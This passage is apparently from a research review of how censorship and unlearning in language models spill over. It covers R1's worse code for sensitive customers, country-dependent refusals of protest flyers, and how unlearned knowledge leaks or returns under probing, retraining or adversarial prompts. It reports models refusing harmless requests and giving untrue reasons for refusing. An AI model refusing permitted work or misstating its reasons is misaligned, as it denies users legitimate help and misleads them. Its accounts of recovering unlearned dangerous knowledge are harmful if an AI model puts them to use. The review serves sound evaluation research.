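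However, R1 could have learned such associations without censorship. The largest effect was for the Islamic State, which has a terrible reputation in almost any country's writing, and R1 refused 61% of requests involving the group. An uncensored model might also write worse code for a terrorist group because of its training text or ordinary safety training.

The sensitive word may also partly trigger a refusal, which disrupts the answer without stopping it, for instance by cutting the reasoning short. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally write more secure code than other models of the same size, so less reasoning could well lead to more flaws.

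An experiment by Naseh and colleagues gives this some support. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other Chinese political topics, and more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing any reasoning. The copies differed only in the censored examples, so those examples caused these changes.

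The changes did little harm to the model's abilities. With 30 censored examples, its score on a mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while its score on a science test rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. The refusals for Falun Gong also don't fully fit the theory, because R1 had written a full plan before it refused.

Rager and colleagues tested the effect of missing reasoning more directly, on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. When they made it answer 100 harmless questions without reasoning, it refused three, including one about types of tea. They also compared the model's scores for two possible first words of an answer:

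S = [score("Sorry") − score("Okay") without reasoning] ÷ [score("Sorry") − score("Okay") with reasoning]

The result was 3.43, and they take any value above 1 to mean that missing reasoning makes refusal more likely. But that interpretation holds only if "Sorry" already scored higher than "Okay" with full reasoning. If "Okay" scored higher, 3.43 would mean that "Sorry" had fallen further behind. The three refusals are easier to interpret and suggest a small effect.

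Another possible explanation is a lack of training data. Tom's Hardware mentions that R1 may have learned from far more code written for American organisations than for Tibetan ones. To test this, CrowdStrike would have needed a place that is equally rare in writing about software but not politically sensitive in China, such as Bhutan. Every place on its list other than the United States was sensitive. A lack of training data would explain somewhat worse code but not the refusals.

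### A failed replication and a missing control

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They included different tasks, different instructions for the judge, and a prompt that described the customer as a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology. None produced the increase in vulnerable code that CrowdStrike had reported.

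This is weak evidence against the original finding, because in at least one of these experiments the judge marked 85% of the code as vulnerable even without sensitive words. The same increase in odds that raises a rate from 19% to 27.2% would raise it from 85% to only about 90%, which is harder to detect. gersonkroiz also points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people attempting the replication had no background in security.

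The most useful test would compare R1 with a version that has had the censorship trained out. If that version wrote better code for Tibet but not for other customers, the censorship would be the likely cause. R1-1776 is a candidate, but nobody seems to have published such a test of its code. Researchers would need to use an uncompressed copy, given what compression did to the smaller version.

They would also need a copy of R1 retrained a similar amount on something else, because retraining can change more than the censorship. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer nearly all their censored questions and compared its answers with R1-1776's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the original's answers more accurate 58% of the time. If R1-1776 wrote different code, the cause could be whatever made its answers less accurate.

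CrowdStrike reports that the sensitive words often affected the distilled 70-billion-parameter model's code even more than R1's. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that this model censored only 0.15% of the questions that R1 censors, and Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study because it told far fewer falsehoods than R1. If the model censors little, censorship is a poor explanation for its bad code. Rager and colleagues, however, found that it refused many political topics. They searched specifically for such topics and counted one as refused if the model turned down at least half of six requests about it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

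### Harmless questions with a suspicious word

Refusing to write code for Falun Gong resembles over-refusal, a much more common kind of spillover in which a model refuses harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a frozen computer program. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal, pairs harmless prompts that contain alarming words with harmful ones.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows how training can tie refusals to a single word. The researchers made five versions of a training set of 256 harmful requests, one version for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In the "kill" version, the roughly 51 answers to requests containing "kill" included a statement of refusal, while the other answers only gave reasons for not helping. The researchers then tested the models on 250 harmless requests that each contained one of the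 five words. Each model became less likely to answer harmless requests containing the word from its training version, and its answers to the others hardly changed. All five models were trained on the same requests, so the refusal statements must have caused the difference.

Measured rates of over-refusal depend on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. Developers have evidently fixed the familiar examples, but models still refuse some less obvious ones.

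Some of these refusals come from an outside filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Retraining the model would not have prevented the filter's blocks, which made up about three-quarters of the refusals.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

Naming a country can have a similar effect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested models on requests to organise people, changing only the country involved. When the request was about China, refusals rose by 62 percentage points for Chinese models and 23 points for American models.

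*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers a wider range of countries. It was published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. Five of the places it chose actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

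Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of the others, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The Board's figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models are less reliable because they conflict. For example, Gemini 3 Flash never refused in the main results but refused 25% of requests about Taiwan in a separate breakdown.

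The reasons the models gave for refusing were often untrue. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it said that it could not make flyers against any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Board emphasises that it sent its requests from Australia, where no such laws apply. But a model receives only the text, and the flyer prompt began with a statement that there was a protest in a place such as Thailand. A model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. This fits the finding that most models refused flyers more often than limericks. It doesn't explain why the models also treated Taiwan differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive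 places, although Taiwan does not punish such criticism and a flyer against its president would be unlikely to offend Beijing. The name "Taiwan" alone may have led the model to treat the request as sensitive, much as the word "kill" did in the training experiment.

The Oversight Board could not determine whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. A *Nature* study from May 2026 supports training data as a possible cause. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), researchers at American universities found that text shaped by governments, especially in languages other than English, can influence models built in the United States. When they asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese it said the answer depends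 on the definition. A model can therefore pick up some of a state's censorship from its training text, even if its developer never banned the topic.

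## Unlearning: how much of the topic stays in the model

Censoring R1 was meant to control what the model says, and it did not remove the model's knowledge of Tiananmen Square. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, which would also prevent it from surfacing in unrelated answers. Every test in this section checks whether the model retains the subject it was meant to forget, so a positive result is evidence that the knowledge persists, but not that it has moved into unrelated answers.

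### How unlearning works

Unlearning takes a finished model and trains it further on the forget set and the retain set together. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give the objective that most methods share, which is to minimise

total = forget loss + λ · retain loss

where λ sets how much weight the retained material gets. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, L, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text. It is small when the model finds the text likely. The simplest forget loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed:

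total = −L(forget set) + λ · L(retain set)

Lowering this total raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, uses only the first term. Since −L has no lower limit, training can keep pushing the probability of the forgotten text towards zero and damage the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds the second term. Many versions use a KL penalty for this term that grows as the model's predictions on the retain set diverge from the original model's.

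Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives the forget loss a floor:

NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model gave to an answer in the forget set, p_new is the probability that the current model gives to it, and β is a constant. As p_new falls, the loss approaches zero and training pushes p_new down less strongly, so the model is less likely to collapse.

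Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. At a chosen layer, it pushes the hidden states for forget-set text away from their usual values and keeps those for other text roughly unchanged. Later layers then receive scrambled input whenever the subject comes up.

### The early tests

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it to continue passages about Harry with generic text, then tested it for remaining knowledge of the story. But a model may have learned about Harry Potter from thousands of web pages, so nobody can say exactly what the training should have removed.

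TOFU, from 2024, avoids this problem with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers first teach a model all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, a second model taught only about the others shows how a model answers when it has never learned about the forgotten ones. WMDP, from the same year, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

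In these tests, researchers generally asked the model direct questions and recorded its most likely answer. Many unlearning methods did well. Later studies used the same material but searched more thoroughly for content that remained in the model.

### Asking about a person without the name

Maharjan and Liu (2026) suspected in *ShadowBench* that unlearning mainly breaks the connection between a name and the facts about its owner. They unlearned Elon Musk from two small open models, using 300 questions and answers that mentioned him by name, and tested the models with questions that left the name out. In one, the model reads that "the subject" founded the Boring Company and has to pick another fact about the same person from four options. They kept only questions the original model had answered correctly, so the score before unlearning was 100%.

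After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, Qwen3-8B still chose the right fact 58% to 69% of the time. It also wrote Musk's name in its reasoning for about nine in ten questions. Maharjan and Liu then used NPO to unlearn famous and obscure people from other fields.

| Qwen3-8B after NPO | Famous: correct | Famous: name in reasoning | Obscure: correct | Obscure: name in reasoning |
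|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Sports | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Entertainment | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The results for famous people are good evidence that knowledge of them persists after unlearning. A model that writes "Elon Musk" after reading about the Boring Company has clearly not lost the link between them. But the prompt told the model to work out whom the question described, so the name appeared in an answer to an on-topic question.

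For obscure people, Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model keeps direct links between facts even when it can no longer name their subject. The evidence for this is thinner, because the full test has only about 8 to 11 questions per obscure person. The famous technology results are also identical to those for Musk alone, so each cell may cover only one person, and 90% could mean nine answers out of ten.

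The original Qwen3-8B also answered questions about obscure people about equally well with and without their names (56.7% in both cases for technology). It may have been choosing the option that sounded most like the question. Unlearning a person would not stop that, and the researchers kept only questions the model had got right, which would have selected for questions that can be answered this way.

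The unlearning itself was also patchy. Gradient ascent reduced the word overlap between Qwen's direct answers about Musk and the correct answers only from 0.31 to 0.27. NPO cut that overlap to 0.11, but it also cut the overlap for answers about other people from 0.27 to 0.10. Llama-3-8B came closer to forgetting Musk, scoring 35% to 40% on the nameless questions, but it also lost much of its knowledge of similar people, scoring 37% to 52% on questions about them.

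### The form of an answer and its key fact

Most of the words in a TOFU answer are not information the model needs to forget. One answer starts with "The full name of the fictitious author", then adds a birthplace and a date of birth before giving the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model only needs to forget the name, but a training method that aims to lower the probability of the whole sentence can achieve that by making the other words less likely instead.

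Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that this is largely what happens. They compared the loss on the two parts of such answers:

loss ratio = average loss on the standard wording ÷ average loss on the name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training suppressed the form of the answer more than the fact. The researchers attribute this to the training concentrating on phrases that recur across answers.

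They confirmed this by supplying the opening words of the sentence, up to the name. The model then completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, including at stages where it had stopped giving the name in reply to the plain question. The supplied words only restated the birthplace and date from the question, so the name must still have been in the model.

This also explains an odd result about retraining. When Yoon and colleagues trained the unlearned model on questions about the full names of other authors, it recovered the forgotten names. Training it on other questions about the forgotten authors recovered much less, even though that training data contained their names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, this second kind of training recovered nothing.

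The same pattern appeared with Harry Potter. Training on trivia about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored more of the forgotten answers than training on an essay about the Harry Potter characters, even though the essay at least partly answered five of the ten test questions. A company could therefore undo some unlearning by accident if it trained the model on harmless questions in the right form. Models that had learned to refuse or to say "I don't know" recovered the answers even faster than the unlearned ones, often almost completely within a few training steps.

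To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set in many ways, so that no one form dominated. The leak with supplied openings fell to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning and to zero after that. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

Language is another surface feature that can limit unlearning. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others and could even strengthen harmful content across languages, which would be a kind of rebound.

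### Asking the same question 128 times

A standard test looks at the model's single most likely answer. But chatbots usually pick their tokens partly by chance, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. If each reply has a probability p of containing the forgotten fact, the chance of seeing it at least once in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A fact that appears in only 2% of replies will turn up at least once in 128 replies with a probability of about 92%.

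Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this in *Leak@k*. They generated 200 answers to each question and calculated the highest score one should expect among k of them. On TOFU, an answer scored 1 if it implied the correct fact and 0 otherwise. These are some of the averages for a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters:

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 89% |
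| Gradient difference | 26% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 11% | 55% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 4% |
| Never trained on the forgotten facts | 17% | 62% |

The researchers conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But in the last row, a model that had never seen the facts scored 62%. Some answers are easy to guess by luck. In a test on news articles, one question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A model that had never trained on the article produced the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

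The difference from that baseline is a better measure of what survived. With 128 answers, it is 26.4 points before unlearning and about 12 after NPO. By this measure, NPO removed roughly half of what the model had learned. BLUR-NPO scored below the baseline.

Leakage also depends a lot on how the company sets up the chatbot. When the researchers restricted the choice of tokens to the most probable ones, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of attempts. This restriction mattered more than lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

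RULE does well because it trains on the model's own leaks. It samples many answers to each forget-set question, adds any revealing ones to the forget set, and repeats the unlearning. It reached 4% with no loss on retained questions. That may be too low, however, because a model that had never learned the material would get many of these questions right by chance. A model that almost never does so must be avoiding the right answers, much as some models in the secret-word experiment steered their stories away from the forbidden word. Comparing it with the never-trained model might reveal which answers RULE had suppressed. RULE was less effective on the news articles, where its leakage score rose from 0.15 for one answer to 0.50 for 16.

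A low score can also mean that a model is broken. After NPO, a model's score on WMDP's biology questions stayed at 26% however often the researchers asked. When they asked for free-form answers, it wrote gibberish.

### Facts with many connections

Some facts survive unlearning better than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's links to other facts predict which ones leak. They mapped 1,296 characters, places and objects from the Harry Potter books, joining those that appeared in the same chapters, and made a similar map for US senators. They then scored each question by the names it contained:

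score = sum over names of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps)

where "steps" is the distance on the map to the nearest central figure, such as Harry. A question full of names close to the centre gets a high score.

They tested four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions better, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on generic replacement text, as in the original Harry Potter experiment, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, they became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models now tended to do worse on questions about better-connected facts.

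Shah and colleagues suggest that training on replacement text hides a fact but leaves the routes to it intact, whereas gradient ascent damages the parameters that connected facts share. To test this, they added more names to questions without changing the meaning. With the added names, correct answers rose from 11% to 69% in models trained on replacement text but fell from 13% to 4% in models trained with gradient ascent. The names may act as hints, which could explain the rise but not the fall.

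In the same study, questions phrased with an appeal to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm...") had the highest connection scores of the four phrasings tested, so after gradient ascent they should have received fewer correct answers than plain questions. Instead, they received more in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The correlations are also modest, since even 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The links between facts probably matter, and their effect seems to depend on the unlearning method, but they only weakly predict whether a particular fact will leak.

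### Looking for forgotten facts in the hidden states

An unlearned model that never gives the answer may still hold the fact in its hidden states. The model turns its last hidden state into a score for every token, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change, so a model could store a fact along that direction without affecting its output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* and then test whether unlearned models keep facts in their hidden states in practice.

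They trained a small decoder at each layer to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the rest. When questioned about the year of a stag party hosted for Elton John, the model answered 2004 after NPO, but a decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Decoders recovered forgotten material on TOFU, on news articles and on WMDP's biology questions, sometimes from models whose answers revealed almost nothing.

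A decoder trained on 80% of the questions about an author might learn things that help with the other 20%, whatever the hidden states contain. The natural control is a decoder trained the same way on a model that never saw the facts, but the main results don't include one. Experiments on simpler systems did compare against retraining. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a simple probe could still identify the forgotten class about 97% of the time in some classifiers that never gave its label. Retraining without that class removed most of the separation between it and the other classes.

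Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reached a more favourable result for unlearning with a different reading. Police sometimes test a suspect by mentioning a true detail of a crime among false ones and looking for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto did something similar with multiple-choice questions, using the hidden state at the end of each option:

w = average of (state for the right option − mean state for the wrong options)

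The method picks the answer option whose hidden state points most strongly along w. When models could answer a question but had been instructed or specially trained not to, the method usually still found the answer, with an accuracy of 85% or more in several of the tests. Accuracy was around 30% for questions the models had never been able to answer. It fell to about that level after unlearning with RMU, and mostly did so after NPO.

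The two studies disagree about RMU. Simple probes had also made RMU look successful in earlier work, but the decoders that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained recovered a good deal of knowledge from the same kind of model. RMU works by displacing hidden states, so a method that checks only one fixed direction could miss knowledge that has moved. Dingeto claims only that no prompt brings the knowledge back while the model is in use, not that it can't be recovered.

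### Retraining, and what it teaches by accident

Further training is the strictest of these tests, and the definition of removal at the start of the report depends on it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a case from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues. RMU had cut a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on only five samples from the retain set, which contains other material, raised it back to 62.4%. Five such samples can't teach a model some 400 answers about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the model.

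Feng and colleagues warn that many such tests are less clear, because a model can learn to answer the questions without knowing the topic. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. It then did better on questions about *other* invented authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently contain patterns that give away the right option. An unlearned model could learn the same patterns during retraining and appear to remember the topic.

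Prompts can have this problem too. In one common attack, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry about 15 bits, and the whole string can carry about 1,500. Recording the right option for 55% of the 1,300 biology questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold all the answers the attack recovers, though this doesn't show that it does. Feng and colleagues tested the idea directly by searching for a string with the help of a model that had memorised the answers. Adding that string to the questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had not undergone unlearning.

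Retraining on the forgotten material itself is the hardest case to interpret. In the news test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the original model scored 56.3 for reproducing articles word for word. After unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and then retraining on a small part of the forget set, it scored 78.9. Since this is higher than the original score, the retraining must have taught the model something new.

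A fair test subtracts what an ignorant model would learn from the same training:

head start = score of the unlearned model after n steps − score of a never-trained model after n steps

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that with every unlearning method, the knowledge returns after enough retraining. A model never trained on the subject would also learn it eventually, so recovery after long training is weak evidence that the unlearned model kept the knowledge. It is more useful to compare how quickly the two models learn. If the unlearned model has no head start, it has to learn the subject as if for the first time. The retraining material also matters, since the forgotten examples restored far more than reworded or indirect ones.

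A model's failure to regain accuracy after retraining can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP after RMU. Some other unlearned models seemed to resist retraining, but they regained little because they had become bad at everything.

### Methods that held up

The best result against a proper baseline comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026). Ordinary updates adjust each weight mostly separately, while spectral updates adjust each table of weights as a whole. The researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of that forgotten part. They measured how much of an answer's opening a model needed to reproduce the rest. Throughout retraining, NPO with spectral updates stayed close to a model that had never seen the material, while RMU with ordinary updates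 rebounded much more sharply.

Other methods passed easier tests or did less well on this one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method called DareU. When retrained on the forget set, models treated with DareU recovered forgotten answers more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model that had not seen the set before. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method of the same name. Models treated with it revealed almost nothing when asked directly about the authors profiled in TOFU: an AI judge gave them a leakage score of 0.01, compared with 1.23 for NPO. They did worse after the researchers retrained them on the whole forget set, although that set contains the answers.

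Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on PARS, the method they propose in their study of hidden states. PARS trains decoders to extract the forgotten facts while training the model to make the decoders fail. On the news articles, it scored 26.8 for word-for-word recall after retraining, compared with 41.5 for NPO. But with 64 attempts per question, its leakage score was still 80.6 out of 100, compared with 90.9 for NPO and 96.4 before unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that PARS cut word-for-word recall after retraining by 61% compared with SAM, a method designed to resist retraining, but the scores in their results table give a cut of about 35%.

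Rewording the forget set is the easiest improvement, and it stopped the names from coming back when the model was given openings or retrained on similar questions. Yoon and colleagues showed this most clearly with gradient ascent on invented authors, whose names the model had learned from a few uniform sentences. But a real topic such as suicide or Tiananmen Square appears in a model's training data in many forms, and a forget set can cover only some of them.

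## Unlearning and concept erasure: effects on other answers and images

After a model unlearns a topic, nearly all the questions people ask it will be about other topics. Unlearning has relocated the topic if the unlearned material then appears in answers to those questions more often than before. Experiments on text have found many answers that got worse, but hardly any unlearned material in them. Image generators provide an example closer to relocation, because erasing a couch from a picture can turn the plant beside it blue.

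### One forgotten word in a harmless question

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, after using RMU to make it unlearn dangerous biology. The model still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the unlearning seemed not to have affected other subjects. They then replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. They dropped questions containing "not" or "except", where the virus might have been a correct answer.

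This should make the questions slightly easier, because a virus is not the answer to a question about contract law. The original model's accuracy generally rose. But the unlearned model's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, from roughly 57% to near the 25% expected from guessing, even though only a single forgotten word had been added, and only in a wrong option.

A second unlearned version, with extra training to make the unlearning more robust, did worse than guessing in every category. That is odd, because a model that was only confused should still get about a quarter of the answers right by luck. One possible reason is that the model chose "SARS-CoV-2", the term it was trained to forget, unusually often. This would be a small rebound, but accuracy scores do not show which wrong option a model picked.

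Thaker and colleagues also put two questions about TOFU's invented authors into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should still know. A model that had never learned about the forgotten author made up an answer to that question and got the other right. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors declined the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a separate classifier to spot forbidden prompts, tended to refuse both questions, although it named both authors in one example.

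The model did give the forgotten name in that example, but the prompt had asked for it, so this is persistence. The missing answers about the second author are spillover. The model trained with gradient ascent answered the second question about as well with the first one present as without it, though its answers were already worse when the second question was asked alone.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, explain the damage by comparing unlearning to a backdoor, a trigger word that an attacker trains a model to react to. RMU displaces hidden states by pushing them towards

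target = c · u

where u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. The push affects "SARS-CoV-2" wherever the word occurs, including among the options of a law question. Dang and colleagues found that a larger c made the model less accurate on questions containing the word.

They repeated the test with nine unlearning methods. Three methods displace hidden states, as RMU does, and their models lost an average of 23% of their original accuracy. The other six work on the model's answers, as NPO does, and their models lost about 43%. The RMU model lost 19%, or about 11 points, much less than in the earlier experiment with the same base model and word. The two teams may have used different unlearning settings.

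During unlearning, the model is trained to match the original model's hidden states on retain-set text. Dang and colleagues' repair adds a little random noise to those states, which makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that a forgotten word causes. On average, the repair recovered 66% of the lost accuracy for the first group of methods and 52% for the second, with results for single methods ranging from 18.5% to 91.4%. The models still did about as badly on the forgotten subjects as before the repair.

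Their theory also predicts only a partial repair. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that the noise cancels the effect of the forgotten word is about

P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + r)]

where η is the strength of the disturbance from the forgotten word and ν the strength of the added noise. The ratio r compares how sensitive the model's error is to small changes with the word and without it. If η equals ν and r is 1, P is about 35%. More noise raises P, but never above 50%, and in the experiments too much noise lowered accuracy again.

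Dang and colleagues expect the spoiled answers to be either nonsense or fluent but wrong. This is spillover, because the forgotten word was already in the question and made the answer worse.

### Gaps in neighbouring knowledge

A model can also fail to answer a harmless question because it is close to the forgotten subject. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. The study used three methods to make Mistral-7B unlearn 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. It also tested a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned dangerous biology with RMU.

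For the first set of questions, they had a language model write safe questions about keywords from the forget set. Instructions for a pipe bomb, for example, could lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate. For the second set, they trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, with the highest reward for gibberish answers. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

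| Method | Neighbouring questions, before → after | Questions found by search, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus mismatched answers) | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

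Ko and colleagues emphasise that up to 98.7% of the answers got the lowest possible score. This figure is for RMU on the second set, where 74 of 75 answers scored that low. But the researchers had kept those questions because the model answered them badly, so we can't tell from this how often a user would run into such a failure.

The neighbouring questions are a better guide, because nobody selected them for their bad answers. The share of their answers with the lowest score ranged from 32% after NPO to 75% after gradient ascent with a KL penalty. MMLU scores barely changed, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the damage.

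The sample answers contain almost nothing from the forget sets. When Ko and colleagues asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model repeated the word "here" over and over. Another model answered a question about losing weight with a remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba. It had been trained with LLMU, which teaches a model to answer forbidden questions with irrelevant text. The irrelevant answers had spread to a harmless question without bringing the banned content with them.

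There is one possible exception. When asked how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment, the RMU model wrote a garbled sentence that mentioned "variola", the smallpox virus. Smallpox is close to the kind of biology the model was supposed to forget. But this is one word in one answer, the question was also about a dangerous microbe, and the scores measure quality rather than how often such words appear before and after unlearning.

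Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the harmless questions it had failed. Its answers to neighbouring questions returned to their original quality, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from zero to 10% with one form of training and to 90% with another. Harmless questions are unlikely to have taught it so much about drugs and weapons, so most of that knowledge had probably remained after unlearning.

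The researchers also tried adding the questions the model had failed to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Harmful answers then stayed at zero, but each new search found new gaps. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar gaps in models that handle both pictures and text. After unlearning, these models can refuse harmless questions about harmless pictures or answer them worse.

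### Recognising an unlearned model

Other changes are too slight for a reader to notice. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's output whether the model had undergone unlearning. The classifier could be right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten subject, and it detected unlearning more easily in larger models. The clearest traces were in the hidden states just before the model scores the next token, and an ordinary user never sees those states.

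Unlearning is harder to detect from the text alone in some models. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the study, reports that after RMU the classifier correctly classified 96% of texts from Yi-34B, a larger model, but only 54% of those from Zephyr-7B, where guessing would get 50%. After NPO, it recognised Zephyr-7B's texts at least 99% of the time, because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general.

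The classifier could do equally well without any forgotten material in the answers, for example if the unlearned model merely wrote shorter sentences. A researcher could use the same answers to test directly for relocation, by counting how often each version of the model brings up viruses or hacking in reply to unrelated prompts.

Unlearning can also leave traces that put privacy at risk. Deepak, Mou and colleagues warn in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that someone may be able to infer which data a developer removed, even without being able to get the data themselves. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals can also reveal what was targeted for unlearning.

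### A blue couch and a potted plant

Pictures make it easier to see where each part of a prompt ends up. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to form a picture. At each step, attention links the words of the prompt to regions of the picture, so in "a blue couch", the word "blue" affects the region where the couch will be. Concept erasure is meant to stop the model from drawing a chosen object, such as a couch.

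Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods with a benchmark called SEE. It contains 79 everyday objects, and a prompt can give an object a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute takes one of three values or stays blank, so there are

79 objects × 4 sizes × 4 colours × 4 materials = 5,056 prompts

The researchers generated four pictures for each prompt, or 20,224 per model.

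To test for leakage, they named two objects in a prompt and gave an attribute only to the one they had erased. After they erased "couch", for example, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant. They used image-recognition programs to check which objects had the attribute. The first two columns below come from these two-object prompts, and the last comes from prompts for objects that the model should still draw. All the results are from CLIP, a program that matches pictures with descriptions.

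| Erasure method | Erased object appears with its attribute | Other object has the attribute | Objects to be kept appear when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 35.0% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 31.6% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 24.4% | 57.3% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 29.3% | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5% | 60.0% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.9% | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 33.0% | 61.1% | 53.3% |

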